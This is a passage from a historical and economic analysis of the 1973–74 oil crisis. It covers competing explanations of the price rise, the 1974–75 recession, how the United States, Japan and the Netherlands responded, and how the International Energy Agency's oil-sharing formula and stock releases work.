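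The December increase is harder for Barsky and Kilian to explain, because the American economy had stopped growing by then and the Arab producers were about to pump more oil. They argue that by January 1974 the price of oil had risen no more in total than the prices of other industrial materials, so it was probably still close to the market level. They accept that OPEC's market power mattered more after January, when oil stayed at its peak price while other materials became much cheaper.

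### Hoarding and the power to set prices

Fear of a shortage can create one if it leads buyers to store oil. Suppose supply falls by 4 percent and buyers try to store another 2 percent. Consumption then has to fall by 6 percent. At a price elasticity of demand of −0.1, that would multiply the price by 1.9, compared with 1.5 if buyers stored nothing extra.

Adelman believes buyers began stocking up well before the war because they expected producers to keep raising their taxes and Saudi Arabia was threatening to limit its output. He attributes most of the excess demand in the first nine months of 1973 to these expectations. Joel Darmstadter, in Resources, also thinks stockbuilding was a likely cause of the price rise, but he says it is hard to document. U.S. stocks of the main fuels were below normal in late October, which is evidence against hoarding, although American companies may have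 tried to build stocks and failed, or most of the hoarding may have happened elsewhere. Hoarding probably explains the December bids better than it explains the tight market of the previous summer.

Adelman mainly argues that the producers raised the price by learning to act as a cartel, and that each successful increase gave them the confidence to try a larger one. He supports this with a detailed history of their negotiations and tax decisions. In 1970 Saudi light crude sold for $1.21 a barrel, and the government took 89 cents of that in tax. By the end of 1974 the price was $11 and nearly all of it went to the government, while the former owners of the fields received a fee of 30 to 50 cents for operating them. Adelman thinks neither scarcity nor a temporary shortage can account for this change.

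After the Tehran and Tripoli agreements of 1971, he told the New York Times that the genie was out of the bottle. *Introduction* (Dahl, Lynch and Smith, 2015) explains he meant that the threat of a joint stoppage had worked so well that the producers could not be expected to give it up. A Dutch study written soon after the crisis, *Government Revenues per Barrel in the OPEC-Countries 1957-1973* (Tamboezer, 1974), similarly concluded that by the autumn of 1973 governments could decree enormous increases in the posted price without any recognizable influence from the companies.

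Adelman accepts that the production cuts, which he estimates removed about 340 million barrels, caused a sharp but brief rise in spot prices, the prices of single cargoes for immediate delivery. The producers then made the increase permanent by raising their tax from $3 to $7 a barrel. No company could sell for less than the tax without losing money, so the tax set a minimum price that did not depend on how scarce oil was. This would explain why the price stayed high after the cuts ended.

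The oil market in 1974 is the strongest evidence for Adelman's view. Demand was weak, storage tanks were overflowing and sellers were offering discounts. The producers' unused capacity grew to more than 10 million barrels a day, a third of their output, yet they raised the tax and the price by roughly another 50 percent during the year. If a temporary shortage or a boom in demand had caused the earlier increase, the price should have fallen. Adelman's later paper, *OPEC at High Noon 1974-1981* (1992), adds that the cartel's members had to make all the output cuts needed to keep the price up.

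Darmstadter, more cautiously, considers it plausible but hard to prove that Saudi Arabia deliberately held back enough oil to support the new price. He also finds that OPEC's output hardly changed during the war and for some time afterwards, but Hamilton's production figures contradict this for the months of the cuts. Darmstadter's doubts about Saudi intentions are more reasonable, since a producer may pump less simply because its customers are buying less.

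Each explanation fits a different part of the price rise. Strong demand best explains the October increase, which came before the cuts and after nine months of rising market prices. The production cuts and the fear of more explain the $17 bids in December. Those bids helped the Gulf governments justify a posted price of $11.65, but that price held through 1974 only because producers were willing to leave oil unsold. Without the production cuts, the price would probably still have risen well above $3, though perhaps not to $11 and not within three months.

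### The recession of 1974–75

The United States went into recession in November 1973. According to Mork and Hall, output fell by 1.5 percent in 1974 and 0.8 percent in 1975. Consumer prices rose by 11.0 percent in 1974, up from 6.2 percent in 1973, and by another 9.1 percent in 1975. Unemployment rose from 4.9 percent in 1973 to 8.5 percent in 1975. Economists call high inflation in a weak economy stagflation.

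Mork and Hall estimated oil's part in the recession with a model of the American economy in which businesses use labor, capital and energy. When energy prices jump, businesses raise their own prices. Wages adjust slowly because employers and workers have largely agreed on them in advance, so labor becomes too expensive for businesses to keep everyone employed. Higher prices also reduce what the existing money supply can buy, which pushes up interest rates and discourages investment. Consumers spend less because more of their income goes to foreign oil producers. The cost of American energy imports rose from $8.2 billion in 1973 to $25.5 billion in 1974.

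In the model, the rise in energy prices lowered output by 2 percent in 1974 and 5 percent in 1975. Actual output was below its expected path by 3.2 percent in the first year and 6.8 percent in the second, so energy accounted for at least two-thirds of the shortfall. The rise in energy prices also added 4 percent to overall prices in 1974 and another 2 percent in 1975. Together with the end of federal price controls, this was enough to explain the whole jump in inflation in 1974, but not why inflation stayed so high in 1975.

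Mork and Hall also found that a different monetary policy could have prevented the recession, provided that the public believed the government's announcements about it. Their two-thirds estimate therefore measures the effect of expensive energy under the policies of the time. The model also treats the energy price as an outside shock to the economy. If easy money caused both the high oil price and the later slump, the estimate would count some of the damage from easy money as damage from oil.

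Hamilton also holds oil partly responsible, but he does not estimate what percentage of the recession it caused. He points out that the lost oil was worth surprisingly little. Even at $12 a barrel, six months of it would have cost $5.1 billion worldwide. American output alone fell at an annual rate of 2.5 percent between early 1974 and early 1975, a loss of about $38 billion a year. By July 1974, American consumers were spending an extra $14.4 billion a year on energy, which was still less than half of that loss.

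Something must therefore have amplified the shock, and Hamilton thinks the car industry was an important factor. Americans stopped buying large cars, and the workers and factories that made them could not quickly switch to other work. Cars and car parts account directly for 0.5 percentage points of the 2.5 percent decline. He suggests that falling consumer confidence and lower spending by people who had lost income caused much of the rest.

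Barsky and Kilian argue that the recession could have happened without an oil shock. Their small model leaves out oil and assumes that many businesses are slow to notice changes in monetary policy. These businesses keep raising their prices at last quarter's rate, so inflation continues to climb after the economy starts to slow. Barsky and Kilian increased money growth in the model by 4 percentage points a year from the start of 1971 and had the Federal Reserve tighten policy when inflation rose too high.

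| Annual rates, United States | 1971 to third quarter of 1973 | Fourth quarter of 1973 to first quarter of 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation in the model | 5.1% | 10.4% |
| Actual inflation | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| Growth in the model | 4.8% | −3.0% |
| Actual growth | 5.2% | −1.8% |

The fit is good, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because Barsky and Kilian chose how quickly businesses catch on so that the model would match the timing of this boom and slump. They also admit that their starting date is somewhat arbitrary. Even without any effect from oil, the model produces a deeper recession than the real one. It shows only that monetary policy could have caused the recession.

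Their evidence on timing is harder to dismiss. The Federal Reserve tightened policy early in 1973 because inflation was rising. Consumers' expectations and the index of leading indicators, which economists use to predict recessions, both peaked that January. Two-thirds of the fall in consumer confidence in 1973 and 1974 came before the oil crisis. Barsky and Kilian (2004) list an oil shock beside each of the five American recessions that began between 1973 and 2001, but the shock did not always come first. The 1990 recession began in July, before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August.

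The two sides partly agree on inflation. Blinder and Rudd (2008), in *The Supply-Shock Explanation of the Great Stagflation Revisited*, describe the standard account, in which food prices, energy prices and the end of price controls caused the inflation of 1973–74. Barsky and Kilian agree that oil caused a spike in consumer prices, but deny that it caused the lasting inflation in the GDP deflator, a price index that covers only domestic production and so leaves out imported oil. When oil prices collapsed in 1986, consumer price inflation fell sharply but the deflator barely responded.

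Estimates of oil's share of the American recession run from at least two-thirds in Mork and Hall's model to possibly none in Barsky and Kilian's. It seems most likely that oil caused much of the recession but not all of it. The economy was already slowing before October 1973, but the slump in car sales is hard to explain without oil.

Other importers had more to fear. In December 1973 the European Commission warned that a 20 percent shortage of oil could reduce the European Community's output by 2 to 3 percent in 1974 and raise unemployment from 2 percent to about 5 percent. The CIA reported that Japan had expected growth of nearly 10 percent but now expected none in early 1974 and a decline later in the year. These forecasts assumed the monthly production cuts would continue. The cuts eased within weeks, but the high price remained, and according to Darmstadter the British and German economies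 stagnated for three years.

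## How the United States, Japan and the Netherlands responded under pressure

A tanker from the Persian Gulf took about six weeks to reach Rotterdam by way of the Cape of Good Hope, so when the Arab producers cut output in mid-October 1973, importers could not see how much oil they had lost until late November. By then their governments had already made many of their most important decisions. The United States and the Netherlands were under embargo and Japan was not, but Arab governments pressed all three to turn against Israel, and all three took emergency measures at home.

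### Price controls and queues in the United States

The United States was already controlling the price of oil when the embargo began. On August 15, 1971, President Nixon froze all wages and prices for 90 days to slow inflation, and the controls went through five phases over the next 33 months. Econlib, an economics website, reports that they distorted the oil industry more than they did any other major industry. The controls began two years before OPEC's production cuts, although The Washington Times (2006) describes them as a reaction to those cuts. By the winter of 1972–73, wholesalers were short of oil and some drivers were queuing for gasoline.

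On November 27, 1973, Nixon signed the Emergency Petroleum Allocation Act, which let the government set oil prices and decide who received the oil. "Old" crude oil, roughly the amount that an existing field had produced in 1972, had a price ceiling, while "new" oil, pumped beyond that amount, could sell at the market price. The aim was to reward companies for producing more without giving them a windfall on oil they would have pumped anyway. Suppliers also had to serve their existing customers in proportion to past purchases, so that the large companies could not cut off independent refiners and gas stations.

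Price controls cause queues because they hold the price below the level at which buyers want only as much as sellers have. To reduce demand by as much as the 7.4 percent fall in American oil supply, the price would have had to rise to about 2.2 times its old level if the short-run elasticity of demand was −0.1, or to 1.5 times if it was −0.2. Controls prevented this, so the gasoline went to drivers who were willing to wait. Waiting took up drivers' time without bringing in more oil, whereas a higher price would have given companies a reason to import more.

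Fear made the queues longer. AIER, a free-market research institute, describes drivers with half-full tanks waiting for hours. A driver who fills up at half a tank instead of near empty stops twice as often to cover the same distance. Many stations also limited each sale to $2, according to Carolina Journal's *Crude Oil Fueling Around Again*, so drivers had to stop even more often. Some drivers could buy only on certain dates, depending on their license plates, and many stations closed on Sundays. In January 1974 Nixon signed a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour.

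Economists are probably right to blame price controls for many of the queues for fuel, since some drivers were queuing months before the embargo. The economist Thomas Sowell told The Washington Times that the controls "turned a minor adjustment into a major shortage". But the adjustment would not have been minor if the price of fuel had doubled, and poorer drivers would have suffered most.

The Federal Energy Administration, which ran the program, also at first opposed extending the Act beyond February 1975, because the crisis was over and long-term controls could make the market rigid and inefficient, according to a White House memo in the Ford Library Museum. In another document from the museum, the agency proposed phasing out the controls on old oil. But President Reagan did not end most of the remaining controls until January 28, 1981, almost seven years after the embargo, according to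 *After the EPAA* (O'Donnell and Glassman, 1981).

### Threats of force and Kissinger's diplomacy

American officials also considered a suggestion by Defense Secretary James Schlesinger to seize Arab oil fields. The possible targets included Abu Dhabi, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. On November 21 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger warned publicly of "countermeasures" if the embargo continued. The Saudis replied that they could cut output further and would set fire to their fields if American troops came. The CIA took the threat seriously. An invasion that destroyed the wells would have been pointless, and Kissinger dropped the idea.

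Kissinger relied on negotiation instead. In early November he had flown to Riyadh to ask King Faisal to end the embargo, and Faisal had refused. *The Power of Oil* (Licklider 1988) describes the strategy that followed. Kissinger would seek a series of limited agreements to build enough trust for larger ones. He would press Israel for concessions but try to keep the Soviet Union, the Palestinians and the more radical Arab states out of the talks. Before the war, the US government had not pressed Israel in this way because it thought delay favored Israel. Now Kissinger spent much of his remaining time in office on the dispute. Egypt and Israel agreed to separate their armies in January 1974, and Syria and Israel did the same in May.

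Although the embargo was meant to punish American support for Israel, the United States made new commitments to Israel in 1975 to persuade it to accept a further agreement with Egypt. It promised to send more arms, guaranteed Israel's oil supplies, and promised not to negotiate with the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) until the PLO accepted two United Nations resolutions on the conflict.

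### Japan's statement of November 22

Japan had no historical connection with the Middle East and did not expect to become a target. In 1970 it was one of only four industrial countries to vote for a UN resolution calling for respect for Palestinian rights. But Licklider writes that Japan was so quiet about its position that Arab governments seem to have given it no credit.

On November 6, 1973, the Japanese government issued a statement on the conflict that closely resembled one the European Community published the same day. The next day Saudi Arabia and Kuwait declared Japan "nonfriendly". On November 18, the producers exempted most of Europe from the December cut but left Japan out, which alarmed the government in Tokyo. Arab governments apparently wanted Japan to break diplomatic relations with Israel, end all economic ties with it, give the Arabs military aid and press the United States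 to change its policy.

The Japanese public was close to panic, and shoppers hoarded toilet paper and other household goods. In December parliament passed two emergency laws that let the government ration oil and control the prices of essential goods.

On November 22 Japan issued a stronger statement. It called on Israel to withdraw from all the territory it had occupied in 1967, supported Palestinian self-determination and threatened to reconsider its policy toward Israel if Israel refused. Senior officials then toured the Middle East promising aid, which by some estimates came to $3.3 billion. The producers classified Japan as friendly on December 25.

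Japan had not met any of the four demands. It kept its diplomatic and economic ties with Israel, and its constitution barred it from supplying advanced weapons. Kissinger's memoirs suggest that he paid little attention to Japanese pressure. The producers announced an increase in output on the same day that they rewarded Japan, so they gave up little by rewarding it. That may be why they accepted so little in return.

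Many of the aid promises also went unfulfilled, and Licklider gives a plausible explanation. Civil servants normally made Japan's policy on the conflict, and they cared a great deal about relations with Washington. During the crisis the cabinet took over and made the promises. Once Japan was on the friendly list, the civil servants regained control, and the Finance Ministry worried about what the aid would do to the Japanese economy.

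### Car-free Sundays and rationing in the Netherlands

The Dutch government blamed Egypt and Syria for starting the war and secretly sent ammunition and spare parts to Israel. Hellema, Wiebes and Witte (2004) had access to classified government files, and their book, *The Netherlands and the Oil Crisis*, is the most detailed account of what the government did next.

On October 30 the Dutch economics minister, Ruud Lubbers, announced that most people would not be allowed to drive on Sunday, November 4. He wanted to reduce the country's oil use by 10 percent. He also asked drivers to stay below 100 kilometers an hour and households to turn down the heating and close their curtains. The next day Prime Minister Joop den Uyl told parliament that oil deliveries to Rotterdam had not yet fallen by a single ton.

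The first Dutch car-free Sunday went well. Children roller-skated on the highways, and the queen rode a bicycle. The government received 120,000 requests for exemptions and granted 15,000, and the police issued only 301 summonses. About 90 percent of drivers also kept to the voluntary speed limit.

Gasoline rationing failed. The government had planned to allow each car 15 liters a week for four weeks. In early January it postponed the start by a week but did not reduce the total, so the ration became 20 liters a week for three weeks. The motor industry's association calculated that at this rate drivers could buy 4,866 million liters a year, compared with the 4,865 million they would have used in 1973 without a crisis.

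Rationing began on January 12. Drivers near the border filled up abroad, and Dutch gas stations that were losing customers stopped asking for coupons. The government ended the scheme on February 4. Gasoline use in January was about 20 percent below normal, which was the government's target, but Hellema and colleagues doubt that rationing was needed to achieve it.

By then there was so much oil that companies were storing some of it in old tankers on the North Sea. Lubbers had wanted to postpone rationing for three weeks, but Den Uyl and other ministers thought a delay would damage the government's credibility. The foreign minister, Max van der Stoel, also feared that the Arab producers would realize the embargo was not working and respond with something worse. For the same reason, officials had said little in public since November about how much oil was arriving. Their secrecy helped protect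 the oil that companies were rerouting to Rotterdam, but it made the public less willing to believe there was a shortage.

### Competition among importers

The Dutch wanted the other eight members of the European Community to share the shortage openly, but Britain and France refused. Britain's foreign secretary, Alec Douglas-Home, said his country was still receiving a large amount of Arab oil and did not want to give the producers an excuse to stop it. France's foreign minister, Michel Jobert, said the Dutch had brought the embargo on themselves. West Germany and Belgium were more sympathetic, largely because much of their own oil came through Rotterdam. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of industrial countries, had a sharing scheme for its European members, but it required unanimous agreement, which Britain and France held up. The United States was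 also cautious.

On November 6 the nine governments published a joint declaration on the Middle East. It called on Israel to end the occupation that had begun in 1967 and said that a peace settlement must take account of the Palestinians' legitimate rights. It also affirmed every state's right to live within secure and recognized borders. Van der Stoel signed it in the hope that the others would then help with oil, but he got only a press statement about how much the members' economies depended on one another. On November 18 the producers exempted the other members, apart from Denmark, from the December cut.

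The Dutch had leverage, however. Natural gas from their own fields met 45 percent of their energy needs, and they exported gas to West Germany, Belgium and France. Belgium's refineries at Antwerp depended entirely on a pipeline from Rotterdam, which carried about 25 million tons of crude oil a year. In November Lubbers told parliament that he might restrict gas exports or raise their price, because the Netherlands did not have to be "holier than the Pope". Van der Stoel took advantage of his neighbors' uncertainty about whether the embargo covered oil that only passed through Rotterdam.

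Licklider thinks the gas threat was one reason the other members eventually responded. Hellema and colleagues credit the Netherlands' good supply mostly to the oil companies, which were already spreading the shortage among their customers. Their view seems right, because the other governments did so little. On November 20 the nine agreed to protest jointly in the Arab capitals. France supported the plan only after the Netherlands and West Germany promised to abstain on a UN resolution condemning French nuclear tests. The Dutch then learned that the French ambassador in Saudi Arabia had instructions that differed from what the nine had agreed.

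On November 7, Schlesinger privately offered the Netherlands American help with oil. The Dutch kept the offer in reserve because accepting it could have ended any hope of European cooperation. By December, Dutch ministers had decided that formal oil sharing would probably hurt the Netherlands, since its gas made it better off than several of its partners. They did not regret the failure of a European summit in Copenhagen that month.

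After the summit, several governments tried to secure long-term supplies through separate deals with Arab producers. These deals did nothing to relieve the immediate shortage, and competing for existing oil can drive up the price for everyone. *Energy Considerations United States Foreign Policy*, an article from the Cato Institute, argues that importers' own reactions contributed significantly to OPEC's success, and the panicky bids at the December auctions support this. In February 1974 the United States brought the main importers together in Washington, which led to a later agreement to share oil.

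The Dutch also approached Arab governments themselves. Algeria had been the first country to stop supplying them with oil, but by the spring it was arguing that the embargo should end. In return, the Dutch backed Algeria's foreign minister for president of the UN General Assembly. Saudi Arabia kept its embargo on the Netherlands until July 10.

### Did the oil weapon work?

The Arab producers obtained friendlier statements from importers and far higher revenue, but very little change in policy. Whether the embargo succeeded therefore depends on which of these outcomes is measured.

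Licklider studied the policies of the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Britain and Canada toward the Arab-Israeli conflict from 1967 to 1982, using interviews and English-language sources. To judge how much a policy change mattered, he ranked the steps a government could take against Israel. For each country, he compared the oil weapon with other possible explanations for changes in policy, such as public opinion and the views of individual leaders. He concluded that the oil weapon's short-term effect was "small or negligible".

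| Steps against Israel, from weakest to strongest | What the five countries did in 1973–74 |
|---|---|
| Criticizing it | Britain, the Netherlands and Japan issued declarations; Canada abstained on a UN resolution much like one it had opposed in 1972 |
| Improving relations with its opponents | Japan promised aid to Arab states |
| Making symbolic gestures outside the dispute, such as withdrawing recognition | None withdrew recognition |
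| Applying economic pressure | Some discussed it, but nothing came of it |
| Using military force | None was prepared to |

European governments refused to let the United States use their bases to supply Israel, and this was the only change that might have had a practical effect. The American airlift went through the Azores, which belonged to Portugal, and the Arab states later embargoed Portugal too.

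Licklider may underestimate the embargo's effect on declarations. He thinks the Dutch would almost certainly have changed their position anyway. But Hellema and colleagues found that Van der Stoel had once criticized his country's vote for a similar UN resolution, and that he signed the November declaration expecting help with oil. Without the embargo, he would probably not have signed it so soon. Even so, he told the other ministers that the declaration did not commit the Netherlands to a full Israeli withdrawal.

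Licklider thinks the oil weapon achieved so little because it put hardly any political pressure on leaders. No prominent politician in the five countries seems to have changed position, and no major party attacked its government for failing to cope with the crisis. Business groups wanted friendlier relations with the Arabs but had little influence. Polls in the United States, Britain and Canada showed little change in attitudes toward Israel. Public threats can also make concessions harder, because the argument shifts to whether a country will let foreigners dictate its policy.

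Other scholars disagree. Klaus Knorr counted the oil weapon among four examples of successful economic coercion, although he doubted that the embargo itself made much difference. Their strongest evidence is Kissinger's sudden interest in Arab-Israeli negotiations. Licklider replies that the United States had settled on its main policy aims long before 1973, was working on a ceasefire before the embargo began, and worried more about the Soviet Union than about oil.

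The war alone would probably have brought Kissinger into the negotiations. But the Saudis had tied the end of the embargo to the separation of the Egyptian and Israeli armies, which gave him another reason to hurry. Concern about oil also influenced Jimmy Carter, who took office in 1977 convinced that he had to resolve the Arab-Israeli conflict to prevent an energy crisis. His efforts led to a peace treaty between Egypt and Israel in 1979, but the other Arab states refused to take part in the negotiations.

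The financial gain is much easier to see. By January 1974 the higher tax on each barrel had more than doubled the Arab governments' oil income since September, though they were selling less. The production cuts were only part of the reason for the increase.

This money may have given the Arab states more political influence than the embargo did. Over the following years, all five countries moved closer to the Arab position in their public statements. Licklider attributes this mainly to trade, because the Arab states had become major customers and exporting countries did not want to offend them. In 1980 the Dutch moved their embassy from Jerusalem to Tel Aviv, and their foreign minister admitted that Arab pressure had strongly influenced the decision. In *Political Power and the Arab Oil Weapon*, a review of Licklider's book, Pipes also distinguishes the failed embargo from the oil boom that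 came with it. Countries usually lose money when they impose sanctions, and Licklider doubts that many others will be able to repeat what the Arab producers did.

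## The International Energy Agency and its oil-sharing rules

On January 9, 1974, while the embargo was still in force, President Nixon invited the other main oil importers to Washington to agree on a joint program of action, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*. Foreign ministers from thirteen countries met from February 11 to 13, as CVCE's *Final Communiqué of the Washington Conference* (1974) records. In November, sixteen countries signed a treaty to hold emergency stocks and share oil in a crisis. They included Britain, which had refused to share oil openly with the Dutch a year earlier.

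### The Washington conference and France's refusal

Kissinger told the conference that importers had to cooperate or face economic collapse, according to UPI's *Oil-consuming nations disagree on best solution to fuel crunch* (1974). The French foreign minister, Michel Jobert, replied that France could not join the united front Kissinger proposed. A week earlier, Press' *NIXONS OIL TALKS France adopts tough attitude* (1974) had reported that France wanted the meeting to take no decisions and the European Community to remain free to make its own deals with oil producers.

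The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later summarized the French position in *Unresolved Issues Remain Concerning U.S. Participation In The International Energy Agency* (1981). France expected an importers' agency to provoke a confrontation with OPEC and to be under American control. It also thought agreements with individual producers would serve it better, and it faced strong opposition at home to a joint effort that required sacrifices. France had been on the Arab producers' friendly list, so it probably had less to gain from sharing than most other importers.

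The other twelve governments spent nine months drafting the treaty. The United States mainly wanted protection against another political embargo. Japan and most European governments wanted secure supplies, and the Europeans also wanted better information about the oil market. On November 18, 1974, eleven of the twelve signed the agreement, together with Austria, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and Turkey. Norway did not sign but joined later, and France stayed out until 1992. Sweden signed on the condition that membership would not prevent it from following its traditional policy of neutrality (Government of Sweden, *Avtal om ett internationellt energiprogram*, 1975).

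### Stocks, demand restraint and the 7 percent trigger

The treaty created the International Energy Agency (IEA), which is based in Paris and belongs to the OECD. The IEA's *Agreement On An International Energy Programme* required each member to hold enough emergency reserves to replace its net oil imports for 60 days. According to the IEA's 1994 official history, the requirement then rose in steps, reaching 90 days on January 1, 1980. The treaty would also let members count spare oil production, or the ability to switch to other fuels, toward this total. But the agency's governing board never decided how much these should count, so in practice members have met the requirement with oil.

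Each member also had to keep a plan ready for cutting its oil use. The size of the shortage determines what members must do, and the agency measures it against average consumption over a recent year:

| Fall in oil supply | What members must do |
|---|---|
| At least 7% for the whole group | Each cuts its consumption by 7%, and they share the available oil |
| At least 12% for the whole group | Each cuts its consumption by 10%, and they share the available oil |
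| More than 7% for one member only | That member bears the first 7%, and the others supply the rest in proportion to their consumption |

The treaty has no formal penalties for members that break these rules. But the sharing formula treats every member as if it had built up its stocks and cut its consumption as required, so a member that has done neither gets no extra oil to make up for it.

### How the formula works

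In a shortage that affects the whole group, each member has a "supply right", the amount of oil it is entitled to from its own wells and from imports. The agency calculates it in three steps:

1. Permissible consumption is normal consumption less the compulsory cut of 7 or 10 percent.
2. The group shortfall is the members' total permissible consumption minus all the oil available to them. The formula assumes that members cover this shortfall from their stocks, each in proportion to the stocks it has to hold, which depend on its net imports.
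3. A member's supply right is its permissible consumption minus its share of the shortfall.

A member with less oil than its supply right may receive the difference from the others, and a member with more must give up the excess. A member can cut its consumption further instead of drawing on its stocks.

Suppose the group has only two members. Each uses 5 million barrels a day, producing 1 million and importing 4 million. A supplier then embargoes one of them and cuts its imports by 1 million barrels a day. The group has lost 10 percent of its oil, so the 7 percent rule applies.

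| Million barrels a day | Targeted member | Other member | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal consumption | 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| Oil available after the embargo | 4.00 | 5.00 | 9.00 |
| Permissible consumption | 4.65 | 4.65 | 9.30 |
| Share of the shortfall, from stocks | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Supply right | 4.50 | 4.50 | 9.00 |
| Oil received (+) or given up (−) | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

Without the treaty, the targeted member would lose 20 percent of its oil and the other would lose none. With it, each would lose 10 percent, and each would have to cut its consumption by only 7 percent if both drew on their stocks as the formula assumes.

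The result changes if one member produces more of its own oil. Suppose the targeted member produces 3 million barrels a day and imports 2 million, while the other still imports 4 million. The targeted member's share of the shortfall falls to 0.10 million barrels a day and the other's rises to 0.20 million. The other member must now give up 0.55 million barrels a day, which leaves it with less oil than the country under embargo.

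But if the supplier cuts deliveries to both in proportion to their imports, the larger producer has to give up about 0.12 million barrels a day. This helps explain why the GAO concluded that the United States would gain from the system in a repeat of 1973 but would have to give up oil in most other crises. For some crises that did not involve an embargo, the State Department disputed that the United States would have to give up oil.

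The third rule in the first table protects a single target in a larger group. If a country that uses 5 million barrels a day loses 1 million, and the whole group uses 40 million, the group has lost 2.5 percent of its consumption. The targeted country bears the first 0.35 million barrels a day, which is 7 percent of its consumption. It has a right to the other 0.65 million from the other members, who give up less than 2 percent of theirs. The target's loss stays at 7 percent however much the supplier withholds, unless the whole group's loss reaches 7 percent.

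A supplier therefore gains little by singling out one member, provided the others keep their promise to share oil. It can still cut its total output, as the Arab producers did in 1973, and the treaty only spreads that loss more evenly. Sharing also leaves the target's allies with less oil, and they may then press the target to give in.

The formula would have given the United States very little extra oil in 1973–74. By Sampson's estimate, US supply fell by 7.4 percent, so the country would have had a right to only the last 0.4 percent, or about 70,000 barrels a day. But the oil companies had already spread the loss among countries. The treaty would have mattered more if the companies had obeyed governments such as Edward Heath's, which wanted them to put Britain first.

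### Who decides

After the deadlock over the OECD's sharing scheme in 1973, the drafters of the new treaty wanted sharing to begin without a political decision. The agency's staff, known as the secretariat, determine whether a shortage has passed the 7 percent threshold. If they find it has, sharing goes ahead unless the governing board votes to stop it. The process can take up to 24 days.

Blocking oil sharing is difficult. In the 2004 version of the treaty, each of the 25 members had three general votes, and another 100 votes were divided roughly according to oil consumption. The United States had 46 of the 175 votes, Japan 17 and Germany 11. Blocking sharing across the whole group required at least 19 countries with 60 percent of all votes. Blocking it for a single targeted member required 22 countries, so the target could prevent this if only three other members voted with it.

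These rules also help a government that fears offending a supplier, as Britain's did in 1973. Its ministers can say that the agency in Paris made the decision and that they have to obey it.

The agency has no oil or tankers of its own, so it depends on the oil companies. In 1981, the 47 participating companies handled about 80 percent of members' supplies. In an emergency, they would first reroute oil on their own initiative. The agency would then match companies that offered oil with companies that needed it, and governments would order deliveries only if this was not enough. The GAO reports that the companies welcomed an arrangement that would spare them the decisions they had faced in 1973.

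### Why members did not share oil in 1979

Iran's oil exports almost stopped in December 1978, during its revolution. The following March, the agency's governing board warned that supply in 1979 could fall about 2 million barrels a day short of demand. That was about 5 percent of members' consumption, and the shortfall would have had to be roughly 800,000 barrels a day larger to trigger oil sharing. The price of oil had nevertheless doubled by October, to between $25 and $30 a barrel.

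The trigger depended on the quantity of oil lost, but most of the damage came from higher prices. If the short-run price elasticity of demand is −0.1, a 7 percent shortfall would double the price. An oil shock could therefore do great harm without reaching the high threshold the drafters had chosen.

Members agreed in March to reduce their demand by 2 million barrels a day, or about 5 percent, instead of sharing oil. The agreement was not legally binding and set no targets for individual countries. According to the GAO, most members fell well short of the 5 percent goal. The State Department replied that savings had reached about 3.5 percent by the last quarter of the year, but one of its officials later called the agreement ineffective. The United States subsidized imports of heating oil for a time, although it had promised to import less.

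Governments and companies also rushed to sign contracts with producers at very high prices, much as they had in the winter of 1973–74. The GAO thought this rush left the world worse off than the embargo had. Between December 1978 and December 1980, the price of oil rose 160 percent.

In May 1979 Sweden asked the agency to apply the rule for a single member, because its supply had fallen by more than 7 percent. The secretariat had not found in Sweden's favor, so Sweden needed a majority of the governing board to vote for sharing. It did not have enough support, and the board sent the case back to the secretariat.

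The secretariat blamed a severe winter, a fall in Soviet deliveries, technical problems and Sweden's own price controls, which probably made the country a less attractive place to sell oil. In June the agency's director found several oil companies willing to help, and the shortage eased before any member had to share oil. A year later he advised members that sharing was meant for political embargoes, wars and major natural disasters, not for shortages caused by normal market forces.

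The board had some reason to be cautious. If other members had to make up for shortages caused by price controls, governments could keep fuel cheap at their partners' expense. But Sweden's experience also showed that sharing was much less automatic than the treaty's drafters had hoped, because it was hard to start without a finding from the secretariat, even though it was hard to stop after one. The GAO adds that the agency's figures for production, trade and stocks in early 1979 were too unreliable to show with any confidence whether a member had passed the threshold.

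The revolution in Iran reduced oil supplies in 1979, and the response showed that members would still compete for oil when a shortage was too small to trigger sharing. Because the shortage affected importers in general, it did not test the treaty's protection against a targeted embargo.

### The turn to stock releases

In September 1980 war broke out between Iraq and Iran and removed about 4 million barrels a day from the market. This time members had much larger stocks. The agency urged companies to use them and to avoid unusual purchases on the spot market, and it let members' stocks fall below 90 days of imports. Spot prices rose by about a third, to around $40 a barrel, but the worst was over by January 1981.

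The agency may not deserve much of the credit. Its official history quotes a study by Daniel Badger and Robert Belgrave, who thought companies would probably have drawn on their stocks anyway because business was slack, interest rates were high and storage tanks were full. But they also thought governments had helped by not bidding against one another and by showing they were willing to release emergency stocks.

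Members had learned that they needed a way to respond to smaller shortages. In December 1981 they agreed to meet promptly whenever a disruption threatened serious economic damage, even if it was below 7 percent. In July 1984 they adopted a procedure for releasing stocks together. Sharing only redistributes existing oil, but the secretariat argued that a release adds oil to the market immediately and can calm buyers who might otherwise hoard. Governments have already paid for the stocks, so using them does not add to the cost of the crisis.

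The new procedure has a disadvantage compared with the old one, because every release needs a political decision. Members also disagreed about who should contribute. The United States held most of the government-owned stocks and wanted to sell them early in a crisis, while many other members preferred to reduce demand. Donald Hodel, the US energy secretary, complained that if his country sold oil while its allies kept theirs, it would be giving them a partial gift. His concern was reasonable, since a release lowers the price for all buyers, including those who contribute nothing.

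In January 1991, at the start of the Gulf War, members activated a plan to make 2.5 million barrels of oil a day available, mostly from stocks. They had still not used the sharing system by 1994. The treaty still contained the sharing rules after its amendment in February 2022, as Likumi.lv's *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2022) shows, but stocks have become the agency's main tool. Its sixth joint emergency action included a release of stocks in March 2026, during the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, according to energy-pedia (2026).

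### Did the agency help?

The political scientist Robert Keohane argues in *International agencies and the art of the possible* that the main job of international organizations is to help governments reach agreements, and that making and enforcing rules matters less. He therefore thinks critics are wrong to judge the IEA by its unused powers. In 1979 and 1980, its officials negotiated informally with governments and oil companies, trying to persuade them to use less oil, help countries that were especially short and manage their stocks in ways that would steady the market.

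The handling of Sweden's request supports Keohane, since companies offered help without any formal order. The GAO reports that similar talks relieved a shortage in Italy. It also credits the agency with giving governments information they had lacked in 1973 and a place to discuss it. This matters because a government is more likely to avoid buying extra oil if it can see that others are avoiding it too.

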